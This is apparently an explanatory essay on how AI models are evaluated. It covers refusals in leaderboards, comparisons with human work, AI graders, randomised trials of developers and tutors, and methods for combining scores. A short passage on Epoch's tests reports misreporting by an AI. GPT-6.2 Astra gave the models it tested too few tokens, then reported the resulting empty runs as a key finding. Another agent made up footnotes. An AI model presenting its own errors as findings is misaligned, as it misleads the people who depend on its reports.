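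The case for the main ranking is that a refusal is useless to someone who needed the work done. Kan and colleagues found that Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity by a meaningful margin at the start of November, although it came fourth overall. They thought Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology partly because its classifiers were weaker. A security team or laboratory choosing a model should care about these results, even if a rival would do better without its safeguards.

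The argument for leaving the fields out is that a refusal shows very little about what a model can do. Kan and colleagues think it "quite unfair" to mark a model down for safety refusals if the aim is to measure intelligence. A company can also loosen its classifiers without changing the model, and its rank would then rise although its abilities had stayed the same. (The cause of a refusal isn't always a classifier. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself declines some tasks that the older classifiers used to block.)

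Each ranking is right for its purpose, but the second has two weaknesses. Dropping a whole field discards the tasks that models did attempt, so Muse Wonder Full loses credit for the work it does best. The change in grading is unrelated to refusals, and when a model moves up the second list, readers can't tell whether the missing fields or the partial credit helped it. The version that Kan and colleagues published at the start of November changed only the fields and was easier to interpret.

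Reporting refusals separately in every field would help. Suppose a model gets 100 cybersecurity tasks, refuses 40 and solves 30 of the other 60. Its success rate for a user is 30 per cent. It solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted, but that isn't a reliable estimate of its ability, because the refused tasks may be harder than the rest. The test shows only that the model would have solved between 30 and 70 of the 100 tasks without refusals. Only a test of the model without its safeguards could narrow that range.

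## Comparing models with human work, and people with and without a model

Testing two models under equal conditions can show which is better, but a buyer often wants to know how a model compares with the people who do the work now. That can mean giving a model and a person the same task and comparing what they produce, or comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

The two comparisons can give very different answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through written medical cases. They randomly assigned some to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and the rest to use only those sources. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and doctors without it had 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92. Anyone who saw only that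 last score would have expected the model to help doctors a great deal. A model can also do poorly on its own and still help people. For example, it may write a draft that no client would accept but that saves the person revising it a few hours.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, started in February 2026 with three tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article from survey results, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. He judged the results by whether he would use them himself, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains.

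Ho wouldn't have used any of the results. The web page worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments in all, the article still had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The agent that moved the finished article made up the footnotes.

In October Epoch published a larger version with six models and 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model was given a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff then graded the work by hand against a rubric of the requirements they would apply to a colleague.

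The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

Models may meet the easy requirements first, so 65 per cent may not mean "two-thirds of the way there". For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader using a long rubric could give that experiment credit for its code and charts even though the report's conclusion was worthless.

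Meeting every requirement is also much harder than meeting most of them. If a task has 20 equally hard and independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65 per cent of the time will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82 per cent, it will do so about once in 53 attempts, and at 99 per cent, about four times in five.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on the index that Epoch computes from many benchmarks. A buyer with work like Epoch's who relied on the index would have thought the choice between them hardly mattered.

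Some of the 17-point gap between the two models may be due to chance. If the test had 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error would be about 7.5 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The result also reflects one small organisation's work and taste.

"Human level" also depends on which humans a model is compared with. When two Claude models analysed a data centre, they met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor but not the one it expects of an employee.

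Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Like other filtering by difficulty, removing the task hides some of what models can do. If the task had stayed as a twelfth task with a score of 100 per cent, the leaders' average would have risen only from 65 to 68 per cent, but the number of tasks a model could take over would have risen from none to one. If Epoch keeps removing tasks when models reach this level, the average could stay at 65 per cent for years while models come to do half of its work.

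### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how many complete freelance jobs a model can do well enough for a paying client. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, says Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges compare each result with the version a professional was paid to make. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

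When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, wrote that the study suggested AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". The following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

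| Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some readers will have seen a score of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 per cent. The figure of 15.8 per cent is consistent with 38 successes out of 240, which would mean three more successes among the last 22 projects.

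The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects and could easily be luck. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is too large to be luck, but the two had different budgets. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise have reached the limit too often.

Better working conditions also account for part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent since launch. The three newest models worked in their makers' own coding tools, had more than 30 professional applications, and could spend up to 24 hours on each project. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved the results, but it gives no score for the same models without it. The rise therefore measures the combined progress of models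 and harnesses, which is what matters to a client who can use both.

If Fable had spent the full $150 limit on every project, each acceptable result would have cost the client about $950, while the average project was worth $600. The true cost must have been lower, since most projects finished under the limit, but the client would also need someone to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240.

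The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on jobs that had taken a person longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. So how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it, at least across work this varied.

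### Acceptance, partial credit and preference

Epoch's 65 per cent includes partial credit for each requirement a model meets, while the Remote Labor Index's 15.8 per cent counts only whole jobs that a client would accept, so the two aren't rival estimates of how close AI is to human work. In OpenAI's GDPval, graders compare unlabelled work from a model and an expert, and say which is better or whether they are equally good.

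Suppose a model and an expert each do 100 tasks, with these results.

| Whose work is acceptable | Tasks | Tasks on which graders prefer the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 20 |
| Only the expert's | 40 | 0 |
| Only the model's | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 |

An advocate can say that half of the model's work is acceptable, and a critic can say that graders preferred the expert's work on 65 of 100 tasks, and both are telling the truth. If the model's failures were mostly small omissions, it might score 85 per cent on a rubric.

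Acceptance is the right standard for work that will go out without further editing. Preference suits a client who is choosing between a model and an expert, but a model can win by producing the less bad of two bad reports, as it did on five tasks in the example. Developers can use partial credit to see whether a model is improving long before it can finish a job. Partial credit is also useful to someone who plans to edit the result, but only if it reflects how much work the missing parts would take.

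A model's acceptance rate should be compared with the rate for human work. The expert in the example failed on 20 tasks, so a model's success rate of 50 per cent should be compared with 80 per cent, not 100. The Remote Labor Index has no human acceptance rate, because it treats the professional's version as the gold standard. Freelancers assembled the projects themselves, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, and few would offer a job that had gone badly. The models are therefore compared with people's successful work, but a client who hires a freelancer may get something worse.

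Human workers also get help that a model may not get in a test. Ho's colleagues usually comment on his drafts, so he thought it a little unfair to judge Claude's first draft of his article and allowed two rounds of feedback. Epoch's later test allowed one attempt. That is a stricter standard than most employees face, but it is more relevant to a manager who hopes to leave the task entirely to a model.

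GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval but scored 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests compare the model's work with a professional's and allow for ties. The difference probably comes mainly from the tasks. GDPval consists largely of documents that its prompts describe in detail, while the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that include 3D models, animation and audio. Epoch AI argued in February that models had overtaken the experts on GDPval without much visible effect on the economy because benchmark makers prefer clean tasks that are easy to grade. Slow adoption could also explain why little effect is visible, so the limited effect doesn't prove that GDPval overrates the models.

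### Who grades the work

A grader who knows that a model wrote a report may look harder for mistakes in it, or may be impressed that a machine could write it. Blind grading hides who wrote each report. It matters most where quality depends on judgement, and where the graders have a stake in the result, as Ho did when he decided whether an AI could do his job. Judges on the Remote Labor Index use the professional's version as their reference, so they presumably know which version is the AI's.

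Removing labels may not be enough to blind graders, because they can recognise a model's style. An evaluator can check by asking them to guess which piece in each pair the model wrote. Graders who can't tell will be right about half the time, so if they are right on 80 pairs out of 100, the blinding failed and the evaluator should report that.

Graders also need the skill and the tools to find hidden faults. One project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. A grader who looked only at the picture would have praised the work.

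Skilled people are expensive, so evaluators would like models to do the grading. In OpenAI's GDPval, an automated grader agreed with a human expert 66 per cent of the time, close to the 71 per cent rate at which two human experts agreed with each other. However, agreement rates don't show whether the grader's mistakes favour one side. If they do, grading more work won't cancel them out.

The Center for AI Safety found this problem. It built an AI judge that opened both versions of a project in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier models, about the same share that people had accepted, then applied the judge to two newer models.

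| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

At these rates, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's results on 240 projects, and the judge accepted about 43. At least 28 of the judge's 43 acceptances (65 per cent) were therefore wrong. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a developer could use it to help decide which version to examine first, but a client couldn't use it to find out how often the work would be good enough.

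The judge probably failed because it had to use the same professional software that the models struggle with. Better-looking work from newer models then made the hidden faults harder to notice. Hong found a related weakness at Epoch, where models rated their own output above better work by people.

Evaluators can correct an AI judge by having people regrade a random sample of its decisions. If the judge accepts 18 per cent of the sample and people accept 8 per cent, the evaluator subtracts ten percentage points from the judge's overall acceptance rate. This saves money only when the judge and the people seldom disagree. GPT-5.5 received so many wrong acceptances that the corrected rate would be less precise than one based on the people's grades alone. The evaluator would also have to repeat the check for each new model, since a correction that worked for earlier models would have failed for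 GPT-5.5.

Automated grading is more promising for written answers with specific requirements. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark of investment banking, consulting and legal work, professionals write a rubric for each task, and about 90 per cent of the tasks require a text response. A model can check whether a memo gives the right purchase price without opening design software, but it may miss a serious error that the rubric doesn't cover.

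### When imperfect work still helps

A model that usually fails can save time if failures are quick to spot. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, and giving it to a model and checking the result takes r hours. If the person uses the result when it is acceptable and otherwise does the whole job, the model saves time on average when

success rate > r / T

If a job takes a person 11.5 hours and the model succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time, using the model saves time on average as long as instructing it and checking its work take less than 1.8 hours. On a ten-minute job, using a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time saves no time if checking its work takes ten minutes.

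In real use, people repair drafts, accept wrong answers and spend time on prompts that lead nowhere. Testing the model alone shows none of this, so the evaluator has to watch people work with and without the model.

### Why trials assign the model at random

Comparing employees who use a model with employees who don't can mislead, because the people who choose to use it may differ from the rest. Suppose a firm has 100 fast workers, who each write ten reports a week, and 100 slow ones, who each write six, and the model has no effect on anyone's output. If 80 of the fast workers and 20 of the slow ones use it, users will average 9.2 reports a week and non-users 6.8. The firm could correctly report that users are 35 per cent more productive, but the whole difference would come from who chose to use the model.

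In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model. Each group will then contain roughly 50 fast and 50 slow workers and average about eight reports, so the trial will correctly show no effect. Random assignment also balances differences that nobody thought to measure, such as enthusiasm or a helpful manager, although small groups can still differ by chance.

Asking users whether the model helped them is easier than comparing people with and without it, and their answers show whether they like it. But a user who finishes a task with a model doesn't find out how long it would have taken without one.

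### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were popular and averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 fixes and improvements that the projects needed, most about two hours long, and estimated how long each would take.

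METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour and recorded their screens. Because each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between programmers couldn't explain the result.

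The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Economists and machine learning specialists had also predicted savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The recordings suggest why the work may have felt faster. With AI, programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Typing less probably makes work easier, and people may mistake easier work for faster work.

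Becker and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to most developers or to later models, but many readers still took the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down. The programmers in the trial knew the code so well that an assistant could add little to their knowledge, and the AI's code often failed to meet the projects' high standards. Most of the programmers were also new to Cursor.

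*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) describes randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, which had a very different result from METR's. Developers who were given an assistant that suggests code completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted tasks completed in ordinary company jobs, and a developer can raise that count by splitting work into smaller pieces. METR measured how long experts took to do work on projects they knew very well.

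METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. These ten now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

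METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it harder to attract people who disliked working without AI.

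For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 60 per cent of the time on five of them and none on the others, so the average saving is 30 per cent. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining six is 10 per cent. Even if the trial assigns those six tasks at random and measures the 10 per cent accurately, it will understate the benefit to this developer by two-thirds, because random assignment prevents bias only among the tasks that enter the trial.

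Timing tasks had also become harder, because a developer who moves between several agents working on different tasks can't easily say how long any one task took. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data were only weak evidence of how much faster.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials in schools measure how much students learn, not just whether they finish the exercise. Three trials from 2026 each reached a different result. Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th.

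| Place | What students were offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini tutor in sessions led by teachers, for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| A US university, with 30 instructors | An AI tutor built into the course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

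In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind equated the first result with more than a year of typical progress. That comparison depends on how much students there normally learn in a year, so the same 0.26 could equal much less time where students progress faster. The strongest students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gaps between classmates while raising the average. Google also has an interest in its own product's success.

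Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that students in Tennessee seldom used the AI tutor. Their trial therefore says a lot about offering such a tutor and very little about learning from one. If a tutor has no effect on students who ignore it,

average effect of the offer = share of students who use it × average effect on those students

A tutor that raised its users' scores by 0.3 standard deviations would raise the average score by only 0.03 if a tenth of the students used it. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor should care about the 0.03, unless it can get more students to use it. Comparing Tennessee's frequent users with the rest wouldn't isolate the tutor's effect on its users, because students who seek extra help may differ from those who don't.

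*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) compared sections of the same university course and found lower final grades in the sections with the tutor. The grades alone don't show why. Students might have relied on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves, or spent time on it that would have gone to better practice.

An earlier trial makes the first explanation plausible. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. An evaluator who measured only the practice sessions would have missed this harm. A version of the chatbot that gave hints and avoided revealing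 answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm in the exam.

The three trials of 2026 differed in too many ways to show that AI tutors work when teachers lead the sessions. Teachers did lead them in Sierra Leone, and the lack of use in Tennessee fits the idea, but the trials also differed in the students' ages, the tutor, the subject matter, the length of use and the teaching that students would have had otherwise. Their outcome measures differed too, and a standard deviation on a maths test isn't equivalent to one in final course grades. An average of the results therefore wouldn't describe the effect at any particular school.

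To test the idea about teachers, researchers could randomly divide similar classes in one school system into three groups. The first would use an AI tutor in sessions led by a teacher, the second could use the same tutor as they liked, and the third would have their usual lessons. All three would take the same exam without AI. The difference in scores between the first two groups would show what the teacher's involvement added.

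### Costs, and models that change too quickly

Trials with people need many participants. By the usual convention, detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations takes about 230 students in each group, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570. If whole classes of 25 get the tutor together, and scores within a class have a correlation of 0.15, detecting the smaller effect takes about 7,200 students in each group, or nearly 290 classes. Trials also ask some people to do without a tool they believe helps them, and they may refuse, as METR found.

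The most serious objection is that models change before the results appear. Epoch published its test of Fable 5.2 eight days after Anthropic released the model. But METR's second trial began in August 2025 and led to a report the following February, and a trial that measures a year of schooling takes even longer. In less than eight months, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold. By the time a manager reads a careful trial, the model it tested may be obsolete.

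Some findings, however, still apply after the model is replaced. METR's programmers misjudged their own speed, and a newer model is no reason to think that people have become better at judging it. Students in Tennessee who ignored a tutor might also ignore a more capable one. By contrast, the 19 per cent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so a claim about AI today needs newer evidence.

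Evaluators can also design trials that allow for new models being released. A school system could randomly assign access to whichever model is newest to learn whether providing AI is a good policy, though it couldn't attribute the effect to one version. A company could run a permanent trial in which each new model is compared with the one its staff already use. People who refuse to work without AI may agree to take part, because both groups have a model.

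The company could then link the results. If the first model cut working time by 10 per cent compared with no AI, and the second cut it by 20 per cent compared with the first, work with the second model would take 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the original time, a saving of 28 per cent. This assumes that the staff and their work haven't changed much between the comparisons, and the uncertainty grows with each link. After five or six models, the company would know fairly well whether the newest was better than the last, but much less about how its staff would perform without AI.

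## Combining results from many uses into one judgement

A thorough evaluation can produce dozens of results, but a buyer choosing one model has to make a single decision. An evaluator can average the scores, compare the models' ranks on each test, or estimate a general ability with a statistical model. The alternative is a profile, which reports each use case separately and lets the reader decide whether and how to combine them.

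Counting wins and averaging scores can produce different winners from the same results. Suppose model A scores 81, 71 and 40 on three tests, and model B scores 80, 70 and 80. A wins two of the three tests, but B has the higher average, by 77 to 64. Counting wins treats each of A's one-point leads as equal to B's 40-point lead, which would mislead most buyers.

### The weights in a plain average

The choice of tests indirectly sets the weights in an unweighted average, even though such an average can look neutral. If an evaluator averages four coding tests and one drafting test, coding gets 80 per cent of the weight. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use software tools for financial work, scores models by the plain average of nine measures. An AI judge supplies six of them, so its scores get 67 per cent of the weight.

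A plain average also gives more influence to tests on which scores vary widely. If models score between 88 and 92 on one test and between 20 and 80 on another, the second test will decide almost every comparison. An evaluator can correct for this by rescaling each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, but a model's rescaled score then depends on which other models were tested.

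| | Reasoning test | Writing test | Rescaled average without D | Rescaled average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 83 | 83 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 75 | 94 |
| Model C | 70 | 40 | 0 | 38 |
| Model D | 10 | 50 | | 17 |

Model D does worse than A and B on both tests, yet including it moves B from second place to first. D's very low reasoning score widens the range of scores on that test, so A's ten-point lead there counts for much less. A and B each have a raw average of 75, with or without D.

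### Tasks as voters

Ranks avoid the problem of scale, and they can be more stable than scores. In *ONEBench to Test Them All*, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025) cite research in which models' accuracy changed from one test set to another while their order stayed the same. Ranks also let an evaluator combine results that have no common unit, such as exam marks and users' votes. HELM, a large collection of language model tests, ranks models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

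Elections combine rankings too, and economists have studied for decades how that can go wrong. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. They can then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. For benchmarks with at least three models and three tasks, it says that no method that uses only ranks can meet all of these conditions:

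- No single task dictates the overall order regardless of the others.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, not on which other models took part.
- The method produces a ranking for every possible pattern of results.

Win rates fail the condition about other models. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models, A, B and C, are ranked on nine tasks before a fourth, D, is added.

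| Number of tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before model D joins the comparison, A beats both rivals on four tasks and one rival on two others, for ten wins. B also has ten wins, and C has seven. Zhang and Hardt divide the wins by the number of tasks times the number of models, which gives 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, so A and B tie.

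With D included, the win rates are 16/36 for A, 19/36 for B, 9/36 for C and 10/36 for D. The paper prints 17/36 for A, which must be a slip because each of the nine tasks produces six wins and the four rates have to add up to 54/36, but B leads either way. B is now ahead of A although the order of A, B and C has not changed on any task, so a buyer choosing between A and B has learned nothing new about either. Adding D helped B because D loses to B on all nine tasks and to A on only six.

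Comparing the models two at a time doesn't solve the problem. A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. These majorities form a cycle, so any ranking contradicts at least one of them.

Zhang and Hardt then measured how unstable rankings are on 18 real benchmarks. For the 11 that use win rates, they searched for the weaker models whose inclusion would most change the order of the top fifth. For the seven that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order on that task.

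The more the models' relative results varied between tasks, the more the overall ranking could shift, with a correlation of 0.96 for benchmarks that use averages and 0.61 for those that use win rates. GLUE, whose tasks are mostly similar kinds of text classification, was fairly stable, with 11 per cent of pairs of models changing order. OpenLLM mixes mathematics, science and common sense, and 54 per cent of its pairs changed order. Repeating one task many times would avoid the instability, but the benchmark would then measure only one thing.

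These figures are the worst that a deliberate search could find, so ordinary changes would usually have less effect. It is also debatable whether the changes are irrelevant when scores are averaged. Replacing 90 per cent of a task's correct answers with random ones shrinks the gaps between models on that task to a tenth, so the task counts for a tenth as much in the average. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to weights, and a user who cares about that task would not consider the change trivial. The search could cut a task's weight to a hundredth of another's. When it could cut no task's weight by more than half, 13 per cent of OpenLLM's model pairs could still change order, and that figure is a better guide to how much reasonable people might disagree.

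Averaging raw scores avoids one problem with win rates, because adding a new model can't change the order of two old ones. It still requires choosing weights, and the scores must be on scales that make sense to add together.

### When a majority gives a clear answer

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible pattern of results, but real results may be more orderly. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) identify patterns for which simple majorities always produce a consistent ranking. In one of them, an evaluator can arrange the models along a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The smallest model might rank highest on speed, for example, and a large one on accuracy.

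One test of majority voting used HELM's results for MMLU, with measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters. Across 83 groups of models and many combinations of measures, majorities gave a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and was consistent in 81 per cent of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

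A majority vote among measures can be consistent and still not be sensible. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was right 65 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 still won by two measures to one, because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were slightly shorter. Few users would give up 25 percentage points of accuracy for that. Giving each measure one vote is a choice of weights, just as taking a plain average is.

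When no consistent ranking exists, a useful approach, suggested by Gordienko and colleagues, is to look for a model that beats every other one and, if there is none, publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 more had a clear winner, and 18 of the other 19 gave a shortlist.

A shortlist can still include a bad choice. In Zhang and Hardt's example, it would contain all four models, even D, which B beats on every task. The evaluator should first remove any model that another beats at everything the user cares about.

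### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index can instead treat each result as evidence of an underlying ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

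C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

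Epoch estimates all these values together, choosing those that best fit the published results. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other. If an old model and a middling one were tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one on a hard benchmark, the index can compare the old model with the new one. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them.

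This is useful for tracking progress, because most benchmarks are either too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. Epoch used it to estimate that the leading models had gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in progress. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

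The index can hide what matters to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the two top models of September 2026.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering index | 164 | 167 |

Astra's lead came partly from mathematics, where it scored a record 170. Suppose a buyer gives software a share c of the weight and the general index the rest. Astra leads Fable by two points on the general index and trails it by three on software, so the models tie when 2(1 − c) = 3c, or c = 0.4. A buyer who gives software more than 40% of the weight should prefer Fable. This calculation is rough because the general index already includes some software tests.

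Epoch had already found this pattern more broadly in May, with Anthropic's models tending to do better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores suggest. But results can differ on other software tests. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored the same as Fable 5.1 and cost about 40 per cent less per task.

The index is also less precise than its published ranking suggests. The 90 per cent interval for an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, ran from 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for Astra and Fable are as wide, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. Even if the lead is real, for models near a benchmark's difficulty it would mean about ten percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and only four on one like WeirdML.

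Epoch AI acknowledges several other limits. A specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Developers supply some of the results, and may have chosen flattering ones or tuned their models to the tests, so Epoch adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. It also gives more weight to benchmarks that carry "the most signal". That makes sense for estimating a shared ability, but a test whose results differ from the others may contribute little to the index and still measure the one thing a particular user needs. Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new results for other models can slightly change a model's score.

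### The case for one number and the case for a profile

The best argument for a single number is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the same training before each test, the table of scores became "essentially rank one", meaning that one number for each model and one for each benchmark could reproduce most of it. If differences in preparation cause much of the disagreement between tests, a single index can describe the results quite well once those differences are removed.

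Even without such training, one factor can explain most of the variation in scores within a field. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that one factor explained 95 per cent of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks.

But a factor that explains nearly all the variation among models can be a poor guide to choosing between two good ones. Suppose general ability varies across models with a standard deviation of 15 index points, and each model's ability in a particular field differs from its general ability with a standard deviation of 3 points. General ability then explains 225/(225 + 9), or 96 per cent, of the variation in scores in that field. Yet if two models are two points apart in general ability, the one with lower general ability will still be better in the field about 32 per cent of the time. General ability explains so much of the variation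 mostly because the gaps between good and bad models are large, but a buyer choosing between good models has already ruled out the bad ones.

Most buyers also use a model as sold, and it can be much better at some tasks than others. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra had come first overall on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering.

Users can differ as much as tasks do. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case with six models in which 40 per cent of users dislike all of the top three. If people try only those three, these users will never find the lower-ranked model they would have liked. A ranking that gave one of the top places to a model favoured by a large minority would serve them better, though it would no longer order the models by average popularity.

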